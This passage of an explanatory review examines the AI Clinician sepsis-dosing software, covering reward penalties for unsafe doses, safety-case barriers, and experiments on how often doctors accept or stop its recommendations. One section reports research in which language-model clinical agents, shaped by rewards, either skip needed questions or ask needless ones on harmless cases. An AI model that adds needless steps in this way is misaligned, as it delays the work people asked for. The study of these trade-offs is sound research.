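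No single pressure separates safe from unsafe, so the researchers repeated the comparison across a range of thresholds. The original AI Clinician made fewer unsafe decisions than the doctors in scenarios A, B and D, and the difference in C was not statistically significant. This fits a system that generally recommends less fluid, which helps patients who already have too much but not those who need more. The statistical test treated every decision as independent, although many were for the same patients, so it probably overstates the certainty of these results.

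Across all 984,269 decision points, the doctors made 21,489 unsafe decisions (2.2%), the original AI Clinician 20,079 (2.0%) and a version retrained for safety 18,929 (1.9%). The doctors' counts in the four scenarios add up to 22,489, exactly 1,000 more than the published total. A misprint may explain the gap, or decisions that fit two scenarios may appear only once in the total.

In this study, a decision is unsafe if it breaks a rule, whether or not it harmed anyone. Patients whose very low blood pressure went untreated tended to have less organ failure and lower lactate, and their doctors may have chosen to tolerate it. Some patients with bleeding around the brain need a high blood pressure, so a large vasopressor dose can be deliberate. The records probably also included some dying patients whose doctors had stopped active treatment. Festor and colleagues did not compare patient outcomes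 after safe and unsafe decisions, because that would have raised the usual problems of off-policy evaluation.

The comparison also places the software in situations that the doctors' treatment created, such as a patient having accumulated more than 10 litres of fluid. Fewer patients might reach that point under a policy that gives less fluid, but other dangers might become more common, and the four rules might miss them because they were written around known hazards.

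### Penalties in the reward

To make the software safer, Festor and colleagues subtracted 30 points from the reward wherever a doctor's recorded decision fitted one of the four scenarios, then retrained the software on the altered records. They found by trial and error that 30 points were needed to change the policy.

Suppose a patient's mean arterial pressure is 50 mmHg, and the software assigns a value of 70 to no treatment and 55 to a low dose of vasopressor. The penalty lowers the value of no treatment to 40, so the software now recommends the vasopressor. If the vasopressor's value had been only 35, the software would still recommend no treatment. A penalty of this kind makes the software less likely to recommend an unsafe dose but doesn't rule it out, which helps explain why the retrained version made only 1,150 fewer unsafe recommendations than the original, a reduction of about 6%.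 The retrained version recommended low doses of vasopressor more often, possibly to treat low blood pressure that the original had left untreated.

The researchers estimated a median value of 99.5 points of reward for the original policy, 90 for the retrained one and 0 for the doctors. They concluded that making the policy safer had reduced its performance only slightly. In *Rewards and reprimands*, Festor and Komorowski described that performance in terms of expected survival, but points of reward are not survival rates. Part of the fall from 99.5 to 90 may come from the penalties, which lower the retrained policy's value even if every patient fares just as well.

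The values are also hard to believe. If survival still earned 100 points and death minus 100, as in the 2018 version, a value of 0 would mean that about half of the doctors' patients died. The 2018 team reported that 22.5% of patients in the Boston records died. The estimates therefore can't show whether the penalties would increase or reduce deaths. The study provides firmer evidence that the retrained software broke four sensible rules somewhat less often than the doctors did.

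### The bow-tie diagram and the figure of 0.881

Engineers often draw hazards and barriers in a bow-tie diagram. The hazardous event is in the middle, with the threats that could cause it on the left, the possible harms on the right, and barriers on the lines between. Jia and colleagues drew two linked diagrams. The central event in the first is the software recommending a sudden change of vasopressor dose. That event is also a threat in the second, where the central event is the patient receiving the change.

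The barriers include software design and testing, the selection of patients for the software's training, the doctor, and the infusion pump's alarm. A nurse who has a concern can also check with the doctor. Each barrier needs evidence in the safety case, a structured argument that the whole workflow is acceptably safe. The National Health Service in England requires a safety case for its health IT systems.

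A barrier included in the hazard analysis may still be ineffective. One of the barriers is "interpretability", meaning information that helps the doctor judge the recommendation. The evidence for it was a chart of the inputs that mattered most, such as the organ failure score and blood pressure. The researchers made the chart with a model that predicted only whether the software would recommend a vasopressor, not how much, so a doctor could not use it to spot a sudden change of dose.

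The safety analysis of the AI Clinician lists the software barrier as 0.881 and the clinician barrier as unknown. The 0.881 has no unit, but it matches the ratio of 18,929 unsafe recommendations by the retrained version to 21,489 unsafe decisions by doctors, both counts from Festor and colleagues. It almost certainly means that the retrained version chose unsafe doses 88% as often as the doctors, a reduction of 12%, and not that the software has a 0.881 probability of blocking an unsafe dose. For the original version, the ratio would be 0.934. If the doctors' true total was 22,489, the retrained version's ratio would be 0.842.

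The missing figure is the share of unsafe recommendations that doctors would stop, and it matters more than the retraining. If doctors stopped half of the retrained version's 18,929 unsafe recommendations, about 9,500 would still reach patients. If they stopped nine in ten, about 1,900 would. That difference is more than six times the number of unsafe doses that the retraining prevented. Measuring the share takes experiments with doctors, and the University of York's *Safety of the AI clinician* describes one in a simulated intensive care unit as a later stage of the project.

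### What other safeguards cost

A hard dose limit, such as the cap of 6 units an hour in the insulin program tested in Liège, always blocks doses outside it, and anyone can check it. But it blocks such a dose even for the rare patient who needs one, and it does not protect against dangers its designers did not foresee. In *Treatment Response Optimized Clinical Decision Support AI System via Digital Twin Simulation*, Qin, Sood and colleagues (2026) added fixed safety rules to five learning methods for choosing cancer treatments. All five complied with every rule, but their estimated benefit on records of ovarian cancer patients ranged from 1.6 to 33.3 points. The rules for those patients mostly checked that the recorded stage was valid and that the patient was within set limits of age and fitness, so a poor choice of drug could easily pass.

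Developers can also keep the software's recommendations close to what doctors have done. Golivand Darvishvand, Prabhakar and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Support-Constrained Offline Policy Improvement for Pediatric ECMO from Limited Clinical Data*, using records of 78 children on ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. They sorted the children's hourly conditions into 100 groups. The software could favour a setting change only if doctors had made that change at least five times in the same group. Otherwise, it kept to the doctors' usual pattern.

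The software's recommendations then differed from the doctors' decisions 20% of the time, compared with 68% without the restriction. Its estimated value fell from −0.18 to −3.04, while a policy that imitated the doctors scored −4.32. The restriction therefore removed about 70% of the estimated gain over imitation. Some of that lost gain may not have been real, because it came from choices supported by few records. When the researchers required ten examples instead of five, disagreement fell to 11% and estimated value to −3.56.

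Agreement with doctors is an imperfect measure of safety, as Golivand Darvishvand and colleagues acknowledge. Most hourly decisions leave a setting alone, so software can agree with doctors most of the time by rarely recommending a change. It can also copy doctors' common mistakes. The doctors in the sepsis records left very low blood pressure untreated in more than half of cases, so requiring a minimum number of examples for each decision would not have stopped the software from recommending no treatment.

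Tang, Modi and colleagues (2020), in *Clinician-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, proposed offering several options instead of one. Their software lists every action whose estimated value is close to the best. If the best dose has a value of 80 and the margin is 5%, the list includes every dose with a value of at least 76. The doctor can then choose by side effects or the patient's wishes, which the reward may leave out. But the doctor has more to read and may give up a little estimated benefit. If the software rates a dangerous dose too highly, that dose will appear on the list beside sound ones. The list could also be long in sepsis, where the study by Park and colleagues suggested that a range of doses may work about equally well.

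*Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (Fatemi, Killian and colleagues, 2021) describes software that identifies treatments to avoid rather than the best treatment. It looks for treatments likely to lead to a dead end, a condition from which the patient will die whatever the doctors do. The higher that risk, the less often a policy should choose the treatment. This approach needs less information from the records, which may show that a treatment tends to end badly without showing which one is best. The doctor can choose among the rest. But confounding can distort warnings as well as recommendations, so the software may flag an aggressive treatment when the illness caused the bad outcome.

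The software is meant to refer a case to a doctor when its estimates are uncertain. To measure uncertainty, Qin and colleagues trained five versions of the software and divided the standard deviation of their estimates by the average. The software refers the case if the result is above roughly 20%. For example, if the five versions value a treatment at 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12, the standard deviation is 1.6, or 16% of the average, and the software goes ahead. If the values are 6, 8, 10, 12 and 14, the figure is 32%, and the software refers the case.

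With this limit, the software referred 13.1% of simulated patients and 39.9% of real ovarian cancer cases to a doctor. A computer model supplied the expert's answers, so the study did not test what doctors would add. Versions trained on the same records can also make the same mistake. If binning had made a dangerous insulin rate look harmless, all five versions might recommend it with confidence, and the software would not refer those patients.

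### Caution can go too far

Penalties and bonuses also determine which kind of error the software makes more often. Murphy and Saenz (2026) show this in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, using language models that question a simulated patient record and then choose an action. A model lost 0.03 points for each question it asked. When the researchers rewarded a model only for the outcome, its average score on diagnostic cases rose from 0.251 to 0.285, but its score on high-risk cases fell from 0.160 to 0.098. It asked 1.8 questions on average, while the ideal strategy required almost four.

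The researchers then trained the model separately to gather information and to act on it. At its best, this version scored 0.248 on the high-risk cases, but it asked too many questions about harmless ones. At least one of 12 attempts had come close to the ideal strategy's score in 48% of the harmless cases, and this fell to 4%. By the end of training, the model had lost most of its gain on high-risk cases and still asked the extra questions.

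In another task, the model chose between no, reduced and full treatment with a blood thinner, weighing the risk of clots against the risk of bleeding. When it was rewarded only for the outcome, it asked 1.4 questions on average and treated aggressively, which suited patients at high risk of clots. Adding a bonus for informative questions brought the average close to the ideal of about three questions. Doubling the bonus raised the average to 4.1 questions and lowered the average score. In this study, too little caution led the model to miss danger in diagnosis and treat aggressively in dosing, while the main effect of too much caution was needless questions.

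The cases were invented, only two of the 60 diagnostic test cases were high-risk, and the dosing result comes from a single training run for each setting. The study is therefore better evidence that such trade-offs occur than of how large they are. Setting the sepsis penalties involves a similar trade-off. A larger penalty for leaving low blood pressure untreated would protect patients whom doctors had overlooked, but it would also lead the system to recommend vasopressors for patients whose doctors had good reason to wait.

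### If rules can define a safe dose, why learn one?

Festor and Komorowski explain in *Rewards and reprimands* that doctors may not know the ideal dose of fluid or vasopressor for a given patient, but they know that more fluid harms someone who already has too much. Rules can therefore exclude the clearly harmful doses, but they don't identify the best of those that remain, so a hospital could still use reinforcement learning to look for it.

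The counts in the sepsis study partly support this. The conditions for the four scenarios were met at no more than 16% of the decision points, so the rules set no limit on doses at the rest. Even where a rule applied, it usually allowed many doses. For a patient with high blood pressure, for example, it excluded only the largest vasopressor doses.

This leaves a learned system many choices, but it doesn't show that the AI Clinician chooses well among them. The rules would also work without a learned policy or an estimate of its value. A hospital could warn doctors whenever mean arterial pressure is below 55 and the patient is receiving no vasopressor and hardly any fluid. In the Boston records, that warning would have applied 15,630 times. Many of those doctors may have had good reasons for giving so little treatment, and doctors learn to ignore a warning that is often wrong. Still, a trial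 of the learned system should include a group of patients whose doctors get only the warnings. Without that group, researchers could mistake the benefit of four simple rules for the benefit of reinforcement learning.

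## Prescribing experiments: how doctors use a recommended dose

The safety analysis of the AI Clinician did not establish what share of its unsafe doses a doctor would stop. To study the more basic question of what doctors do with any recommended treatment, researchers have given them written cases. Dozens of doctors can treat the same case, and researchers can deliberately give bad advice without putting a patient at risk. But the doctors can't examine anyone or watch a dose take effect, and they know that a bad choice will hurt nobody.

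### The AI Clinician's doses on a screen

*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with 86 intensive care doctors, 31 of them senior. Each doctor worked through 16 sepsis cases from the Boston records, the first four for practice, and for each one chose doses of fluid and vasopressor for the next hour.

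Each doctor used four different screens, each for different patients. The first showed only the patient's data. The second added the range of doses that doctors in the records had given to patients in the same state. The third instead added the AI Clinician's two doses, and the fourth added those doses with an explanation, which listed the five measurements that best matched the typical patient in that state. The researchers then compared the doses that different doctors had chosen for the same patient.

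| Added to the patient's data | Average difference in fluid (mL per hour) | Average difference in vasopressor (µg/kg/min) |
|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 | 0.04 |
| AI Clinician's doses | 90 | 0.05 |
| AI Clinician's doses with an explanation | 85 | 0.05 |

The AI Clinician's doses had a statistically significant effect, with or without the explanation, but other doctors' doses did not. The figures in the table count increases and decreases alike. Because doctors differ, these figures would be above zero even if the added information had no effect, so part of the 90 mL is probably ordinary variation.

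Seeing a suggested dose made doses vary less between doctors when the suggestion was lower than what doctors chose unaided, but more when it was higher. A hospital that adopted such software to make care more uniform could therefore see doses vary more for some patients.

Adding the explanation did not increase the recommendation's influence on doctors. They rated the explanation's usefulness at about 2 out of 5, and those who rated it higher did not follow the explained advice more closely. Some commented that the listed measurements made no physiological sense. Doctors also spent about 80 seconds on a case whichever screen they saw, so they may have given the explanation little thought. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues investigated this in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* by recording where 19 intensive care physicians looked.

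### How far a doctor moves towards the advice

Nagendran and colleagues did not record what each doctor would have prescribed before seeing the advice. Other researchers ask for a first answer, show the advice and then ask for a final answer, which lets them calculate how much influence the advice had:

influence = (final dose − first dose) / (advised dose − first dose)

Suppose a doctor first chooses 0.10 µg/kg/min of norepinephrine, the software recommends 0.30, and the doctor settles on 0.20. The influence is (0.20 − 0.10) / (0.30 − 0.10), or 0.5, because the doctor moved halfway to the recommended dose. A doctor who keeps the first dose scores 0, and one who adopts the recommended dose scores 1.

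If the patient needs 0.30, the advice has halved the doctor's error, but if the patient needs 0.10, it has led the doctor to double a dose that was correct. The influence is 0.5 in both cases because it measures how far the advice moved the dose, not whether the new dose is safer.

The same average influence can also involve different risks. The average is the same whether ten doctors each move halfway to the recommended dose or five adopt it and five ignore it. But if that dose is dangerous, in the second case five patients receive it in full.

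Panigutti, Beretta and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the impact of explanations on advice-taking*, used a version of this ratio, the weight of advice, that ignores plus and minus signs, so a doctor who moves away from the advice can score the same as one who moves towards it. The ratio is also undefined when the first answer equals the advice, so the researchers had to drop two participants. In a dosing study, the same exclusion would remove every case in which the doctor and the software agreed from the start.

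The same shift did both good and harm in a pathology study, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026). Experts judged whether the percentage of tumour cells in a sample was above or below 25%, then saw an AI estimate. In 67 of 560 assessments, they changed their answer to agree with the AI. The change corrected a mistake in 29 cases and replaced a right answer with a wrong one in 38.

### Taking part of a recommendation

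Many doctors accept only part of a recommended treatment plan. For *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, researchers rebuilt the AI Clinician on newer Boston records. They then asked 24 intensive care clinicians from one American hospital system to treat four patients each while thinking aloud. The researchers deliberately picked moments when the software's advice differed from what doctors had most often done. The clinicians decided only whether to raise, lower or maintain each treatment.

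The clinicians saw no advice for their first patient and only the recommended doses for the second. For the third, the screen also showed which measurements had determined the patient's state, and for the fourth it compared five possible treatments. Clinicians chose the same plan as the software 42% of the time when they saw its advice and 33% when they did not. With so few decisions, this difference could easily be due to chance.

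Clinicians' agreement with the choice made by most senior doctors fell from 63% without advice to 50% with it. But only six of the 36 decisions that departed from the seniors' choice fully matched the software's recommendation. The advice may have moved clinicians away from usual practice, but not all the way to the recommended plan.

The clinicians' spoken comments help explain this. Seven ignored the advice for every patient. Three accepted either all of the advice or none of it, depending on how sure they were, and two always accepted at least part. The other twelve, whom the researchers called negotiators, weighed each part of a plan separately. One agreed with a small dose of norepinephrine but wanted to give fluid first and add the drug only if the patient had not responded within a couple of hours.

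Clinicians had several reasons for leaving part of a plan out:

- Eleven wanted information that the software lacked. They would have raised the patient's legs to see whether fluid helped, for instance, or looked at the heart with ultrasound.
- Eight expected the software to follow guidelines, which generally call for fluid before vasopressors.
- Some thought the doses odd. The software's third fluid level was 75 mL over four hours, which one clinician compared to "sprinkling water on her."
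- Several were unwilling to commit to a risky treatment for four hours and wanted to check its effect sooner.

The first reason is what hospitals hope for from oversight, while the last two come from how the designers divided up doses and time. Whatever the reason, partial acceptance complicates evaluation. The AI Clinician scores each pair of doses as one action, so a doctor who accepts the recommended vasopressor dose but doubles the fluid has chosen a different action, which the software may rate poorly. Off-policy evaluation of the original policy can't show how patients would fare when doctors follow only part of a recommendation.

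Clinicians also disagreed about what evidence would persuade them. Some asked for a randomized trial. Others wanted to compare the outcomes of patients whose doctors accepted the advice with those of patients whose doctors rejected it, which can mislead for the same reasons as the vasopressin study. One wanted proof that the software matched their own decisions 95% of the time, although software that did so would add little to that clinician's judgment.

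### Deliberately wrong advice

The sepsis experiments described so far had no agreed right answer. Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021) created one for antidepressants in *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*. Five experts scored each of 24 drugs as a best (1 point), fair (0.5) or poor (0) choice for each invented patient. Then 220 American clinicians, mostly psychiatrists, chose drugs for 17 cases. They saw no recommendation in five cases, a drug the experts favoured in eight, and a poor choice in four, such as venlafaxine for a patient with heart disease caused by high blood pressure.

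The researchers wrote the recommendations themselves but told the clinicians that machine learning models had produced them. The study therefore did not test reinforcement learning or any working system.

Clinicians averaged 0.357 points without advice, 0.384 with good advice and 0.299 with bad advice. Only the drop with bad advice was statistically significant. If the small gain from good advice is real, bad advice lowered scores about twice as much as good advice raised them, so the two effects would cancel out when about a third of the recommendations are wrong. A third were wrong in this experiment, and clinicians did no better overall with advice than without it. They would have averaged 0.667 if they had always taken the top recommendation.

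Clinicians were about equally confident in their choices whether the advice was good, bad or absent, so their confidence would not have revealed bad advice. Those who called themselves extremely familiar with machine learning chose the recommended drug 5% of the time, compared with 34% for those who knew nothing about it. But accuracy tended to fall as familiarity rose, so following the advice less often did not mean judging it well.

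### Improving on a poor recommendation

Clinicians in Jacobs and colleagues' study could choose a good or a poor drug but could not adjust a dose, whereas sepsis doctors have more room to adapt. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) tested 228 American critical care physicians in late 2025. Each physician treated four to six complicated patients, one of them without AI advice. Five experts had rated every possible treatment beforehand without seeing the AI's output.

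This software found the 100 past records most like the patient's, grouped them by treatment and recommended the treatment with the lowest death rate. It did not use reinforcement learning either. In importance sampling on past records, it scored better than the doctors overall, but not among patients with abnormal results in many body systems. The researchers chose difficult cases of this kind and randomly assigned each physician to one form of advice.

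| Advice shown | Physicians chose a top-rated treatment | Expected result if they had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three treatments to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three treatments to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians given a single recommendation did far better than they would have by following it. They also did significantly better than physicians told what to avoid, but their advantage over physicians without advice could be due to chance (p = 0.077).

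They did not achieve this by recognising and rejecting bad advice. They chose the recommended treatment 27% of the time, compared with 8% among physicians who had not seen it, and the increase was not clearly smaller when the advice was poor. But poor advice seemed to lead more of them to choose a neighbouring plan, which matched the recommended dose of either fluid or vasopressor and differed by one level on the other. Such plans rose from 26% to 39% of choices, although this increase on its own was not statistically significant. When the advice was poor, neighbouring plans were much more likely to be top-rated than plans further from the recommendation.

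Sivaraman and colleagues suggest that a recommendation the physicians disagreed with made them think again about the patient. Seven physicians, five of whom had seen a single recommendation, wrote that the advice had made them think harder. This is encouraging for oversight, but it depends on a good treatment being close to the bad recommendation. A doctor who moves one level away from a nearly right plan may reach the best one, but the same adjustment to a massive overdose still leaves the dose far too high. With only six cases, the experiment can't show how often the software's errors are that small.

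### Advice that departs from guidelines

Some refusals are easier to understand when the advice contradicts a published guideline. In *Individualized Therapy Optimization for Type 2 Diabetes* (2026), Lozhkina, Piazza and colleagues asked 12 general practitioners and 12 specialists to compare guideline treatment with software advice for 18 patients. The software was a neural network trained by supervised learning, which uses examples with known answers. It first learned to reproduce the guidelines. The researchers then retrained it on the results of 597 past treatments to predict whether a drug combination would lower a patient's glucose without weight gain. Unlike reinforcement learning, it judged one treatment at a time and did not plan a sequence.

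For one group of patients, the software recommended replacing insulin with a pill that makes the kidneys excrete glucose. The general practitioners found this useful, but would have reduced the insulin gradually. For another group, the software recommended stopping insulin, while the guidelines recommended only reducing it. The general practitioners and the specialists both resisted stopping it, and the specialists said that these patients' glucose was too high. The general practitioners were sceptical of a third recommendation because of its cost and possible side effects, and the specialists generally agreed.

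Lozhkina and colleagues report that doctors did not routinely follow the software's advice, but they give no acceptance rate. It is also unclear whether following the advice would have helped patients. Among past patients whose treatment happened to match it, 22 of 34 met their glucose and weight goals, compared with 20 of 37 whose doctors had followed the guidelines. This difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.48).

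### When overriding becomes a habit

Doctors may also stop judging each recommendation on its merits. Shafti, Derks and colleagues (2022) point out in *The Response Shift Paradigm to Quantify Human Trust in AI Recommendations* that hospital staff often ignore "smart" alerts. Suppose a doctor receives 100 drug warnings a week, and 95 concern risks that the doctor has already considered. Dismissing them all unread saves time and is right 95 times. This could become a habit, because the doctor may never see any harm from dismissing the other five.

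Clinicians could also start to ignore dose recommendations that are often wrong or arrive too often. One clinician in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* was "rapidly losing faith" after the software recommended a vasopressor for a patient whose blood pressure was not low. The researchers also noticed that clinicians' trust in the software rarely depended on the type of patient. A clinician who has decided that the software is poor may therefore ignore it even when it is right.

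A drug alert, however, interrupts an order the doctor has already chosen, so dismissing it is the quickest way to continue. A recommended dose often comes before the doctor has chosen one, and rejecting it means working out another. With a default order, accepting is the easy habit. Nurses in the insulin trial by Dubois and colleagues followed more than 98% of recommendations on real wards, a very different response from the one unwanted alerts get. Designers who worry that doctors will ignore their software, as they do drug alerts, may need to worry more that doctors will accept its recommendations too readily.

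### Explanations, options and delayed advice

Clinicians generally like explanations. Those in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* rated the advice 0.83 points more useful on a seven-point scale when it came with a chart of important measurements, but they always saw the plain version first and may just have grown used to the software. Heart specialists and other staff interviewed for *Prescribing a dose of transparency* strongly supported similar charts, and many said the charts matched their clinical experience. An explanation that confirms what a doctor already believes may reassure them even when the recommended dose is wrong.

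Explanations can also make advice more persuasive. Panigutti and colleagues asked 28 healthcare workers, mostly nurses, to estimate a patient's risk of a heart attack before and after seeing a prediction. The prediction had more influence when it came with an explanation. However, the researchers used only correct predictions, so the experiment can't show whether explanations help people reject wrong ones.

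Jacobs and colleagues did test that and found no such protection. With bad advice, clinicians scored 0.298 with no explanation and 0.262 with a list of the patient features behind the advice. Only the second score was significantly below the 0.357 they scored without advice. They scored 0.327 when the explanation gave prescribing rules, such as preferring a sedating drug for a patient with insomnia. The differences between explanations may be chance, but a doctor can at least check a rule against the patient. Shafti and colleagues sometimes showed people an explanation that belonged to a different model. According to Nagendran and colleagues, explanations in that experiment increased the influence of the advice whether or not they matched the model.

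In the 2026 sepsis experiment, physicians given two or three treatment options did no better than those without advice. Tang, Modi and colleagues had proposed offering several options, which seems a natural way to keep the doctor thinking. Physicians given options chose a listed treatment more often than unaided physicians did, but apparently did not distinguish good lists from poor ones. Some found it frustrating to receive opposing recommendations with similar confidence. Software that only warns doctors which treatments to avoid could also do harm. When such a list in the experiment wrongly included good treatments, the share of physicians choosing a listed treatment fell from 15.5% to 4.1%.

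Software can also withhold advice that is likely to be wrong. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, with 259 hospital clinicians treating written cases of acute breathing failure. The software predicted whether the patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease, each of which has a standard treatment. Clinicians made the right treatment decision 62% of the time without the software and 50% of the time when they saw wrong predictions. When the software hid those predictions and told clinicians the decision was theirs, they were right 55% of the time.

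Withholding the predictions stopped the extra unnecessary treatment but not the undertreatment. Clinicians failed to give a needed treatment 31% of the time without the software and 42% of the time when it withheld its prediction, about as often as when it showed a wrong one. They may have taken a missing prediction to mean that the patient did not have the condition, although they had ticked a box to confirm that it did not mean this. The researchers used the known diagnoses to decide which predictions to withhold, so they caught every wrong one, whereas real software would miss some. Referring uncertain cases to a doctor, as in the cancer system by Qin and colleagues, therefore does not guarantee that the doctor will decide as they would have without the software.

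Delayed display is the least tested of these choices. In the workflow designed by Jia and colleagues, doctors commit to a dose before they see the software's. This gives them a chance to think independently, but it takes longer, and a doctor who has already committed to a dose may defend it against better advice. Shafti and colleagues used this order with 167 online participants who predicted students' exam grades. Advice from the more accurate model reduced their errors, while advice from the less accurate one made no significant difference. Everyone answered before seeing the advice, so the experiment doesn't show whether the delay protected them from bad advice. To find out, researchers would have to randomly assign doctors to see the same good and bad doses either immediately or after choosing their own.

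## Safe and unsafe advice in a simulated intensive care ward

The experiments with written cases showed that a recommended dose influences doctors, but did not measure how often doctors would block a dangerous one at the bedside. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) measured this with 38 intensive care doctors on a mock ward at Imperial College London.

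### Six patients on a mock ward

Each doctor saw six simulated patients with sepsis. The room held a mannequin to examine, a working monitor, a paper chart, a handover note and a large screen for the software. A researcher played the nurse and gave only standard answers. After assessing the patient, the doctor chose doses of fluid and norepinephrine for the next hour and said whether they wanted help from a senior colleague. Doctors who were senior themselves could ask for a second opinion.

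The screen then showed the recommended doses with four explanations, and the doctor answered the same questions again. Finally, the researchers asked whether the doctor would stop the recommended doses if a machine were about to give them automatically. They had explained beforehand that a doctor might disagree with a dose without thinking it dangerous enough to stop.

The stop rate therefore describes oversight of automatic delivery. When software only advises, the patient gets no dose until someone orders one, so a doctor who would have let an unsafe dose run might still have prescribed a safer one.

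The researchers invented all the recommendations. The doctors saw 228, of which 152 were safe and 76 were unsafe, two for each doctor. The first recommendation each doctor saw was always safe, so that the doctors began with some trust in the software. An unsafe recommendation was an extreme overdose or underdose of fluid, vasopressor or both. One patient was a man on a high and rising dose of norepinephrine after surgery for a perforated colon, and the unsafe advice was to stop the drug. Another was a young woman with infected, leaking heart valves, and the unsafe advice would have sharply raised her vasopressor dose, making her damaged heart pump against more resistance.

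### Stopping a dose and asking for help

| | Unsafe advice (76 cases) | Safe advice (152 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor would stop it | 83% (95% confidence interval 75–91) | 29% (21–37) |
| Doctor wanted senior help or a second opinion | 57% | 36% |
| Average change in fluid dose (mL per hour) | 40 | 80 |
| Average change in vasopressor dose (µg/kg/min) | 0.08 | 0.01 |

The paper's abstract gives a higher figure, reporting that 92% of clinicians rejected unsafe recommendations and 29% rejected safe ones. The 92% includes doctors who asked for a senior opinion without stopping the dose, while the 29% counts only those who stopped it. Doctors stopped 63 of the 76 unsafe recommendations, asked for a senior opinion without stopping another seven, and did neither for six. Counted the same way, the figure for safe recommendations would be between 36% and 65%, because doctors asked for a senior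 opinion in 36% of those cases and stopped the dose in 29%, and the total depends on how often they did both.

Counting a request for help as a rejection is generous, because a request protects the patient only if a colleague comes in time and rejects the dose. Doctors also wanted help in 40% of cases before they had seen any advice, so many requests probably had more to do with a difficult patient than with a suspicious dose. If those colleagues stopped unsafe advice 83% of the time, as the senior doctors in the experiment did, the combined figure would be about 91%. It would fall to 83% on a night shift with nobody to ask.

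### Junior and senior doctors

Festor and colleagues report that junior doctors, with less than five years in intensive care, stopped 79% of unsafe recommendations and senior doctors stopped 83%. Those figures can't average to the 83% reported for the whole group. The paper describes the split between juniors and seniors as even, but elsewhere gives 55% as senior, which would mean 21 seniors and 17 juniors. The percentages would then fit seniors stopping 35 of 42 unsafe recommendations and juniors stopping 27 of 34. That makes 62 in all, one fewer than the 63 implied by the overall rate. A misprint or a single miscounted decision could explain the difference.

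The published p-value for the difference, 0.11, also looks wrong, since the test the paper describes gives about 0.66 for these percentages. Either way, the study offers no good evidence that senior doctors are better at stopping unsafe doses, though with so few doctors it could have missed a real difference.

Juniors asked for help in 70% of cases, compared with 28% for seniors. If requests for help count as well as stops, juniors caught 94% of unsafe recommendations and seniors 91%. Festor and colleagues suggest that juniors might use some tools only if they can reach a senior doctor. That seems sensible, but it doesn't address seniors' own mistakes. Seniors neither stopped nor asked for help with about four of their 42 unsafe recommendations, and they are unlikely to get a second opinion unless they ask for one.

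### Pressure from the nurse

The nurse then made up to three scripted attempts to change each doctor's mind about one of the two unsafe recommendations they had received. The decision stayed the same in 36 of 38 cases. In the other two, junior doctors who had wanted to stop the unsafe dose agreed to let it run.

Two out of 38 is 5%, but the true rate could be from about 1% to 18%. The doctors had given their answers before the nurse spoke, so the 83% stop rate apparently leaves out these two reversals. Including them would lower it to 80%.

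On a real ward, a nurse would more often question a strange dose, which is one of the usual safeguards. In the experiment, the nurse put pressure on the doctor instead. This was a reasonable way to study persuasion, but it can't show how many unsafe doses a doctor and a nurse would catch together. Festor and colleagues think a short briefing on the software's benefits, limits and legal status might have prevented both reversals, but they did not test one.

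### Rejected advice can still change a dose

Doctors changed at least one of their doses in 105 of the 228 cases (46%) after seeing the advice. On average, unsafe advice changed fluid doses by half as much as safe advice did, but changed vasopressor doses by eight times as much.

Doctors can reject a dose as dangerous and still move towards it. The influence measure in the prescribing experiments did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe advice, and a similar influence produces a larger change when the advice is further from the doctor's original dose. Suppose a doctor has chosen 0.10 µg/kg/min of norepinephrine and moves a tenth of the way to the recommended dose. If the software recommends 0.20, the doctor ends at 0.11. If it recommends 0.90, the doctor ends at 0.18, an 80% increase. The stop rate does not measure these changes in dose.

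The unsafe advice clearly shifted the vasopressor doses that doctors chose for one patient, an elderly woman with a urinary infection. The shift was not apparent among doctors who did not ask for help, so the advice seems to have most swayed the doctors who wanted a second opinion. This is reassuring for a ward where a colleague is available.

### Where the doctors looked

The 38 doctors wore glasses that recorded where they were looking, but the glasses worked properly for only 19 of them. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues analysed the recordings from those 19 in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (2024). The doctors averaged 962 fixations (moments when the eyes rest on one spot) on the software's screen when the advice was unsafe, 37% more than the 704 when it was safe.

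It was unclear whether doctors also paid more attention to the explanations when the advice was unsafe. The explanations described how much better the software rated its chosen dose than the alternatives, how the dose would change the predicted risk of death, which five measurements mattered most, and which three past cases had most influenced the advice. Explanations received an average of 94 fixations with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice, but this difference could be due to chance, and the sample of 19 doctors was too small to tell. Doctors also did not look significantly more at the chart, the monitor or the mannequin after unsafe advice.

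Festor and colleagues saw no outward sign that doctors were trying to "debug" the recommendation, perhaps because the doctors didn't need to. A doctor who has just examined a patient and chosen a small dose can reject an enormous one without rereading the chart. If a dose were wrong for a less obvious reason, such as an outdated test result, the doctor would need to check the patient's data again, and the experiment doesn't show whether doctors would do so.

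The results are also a weak test of explanations, because each patient's explanations were the same whether the dose was safe or unsafe. Studying them closely would have done little to help a doctor tell the two apart. Explanations that exposed a mistake might have drawn more attention and been more useful. Doctors rated the explanations' usefulness at an average of 3.2 out of 4, but they did not look more at the ones they rated highly. A hospital that relied on such ratings could conclude that explanations were protecting patients when doctors were hardly reading them.

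### If one recommendation in 100 is unsafe

A third of the advice in the experiment was unsafe, so doctors who stopped a dose were usually right. Of the 107 recommendations they stopped, 63 (59%) were unsafe. No hospital would knowingly use software that gave unsafe advice so often. By comparison, the retrained AI Clinician broke its developers' safety rules at only 1.9% of decision points.

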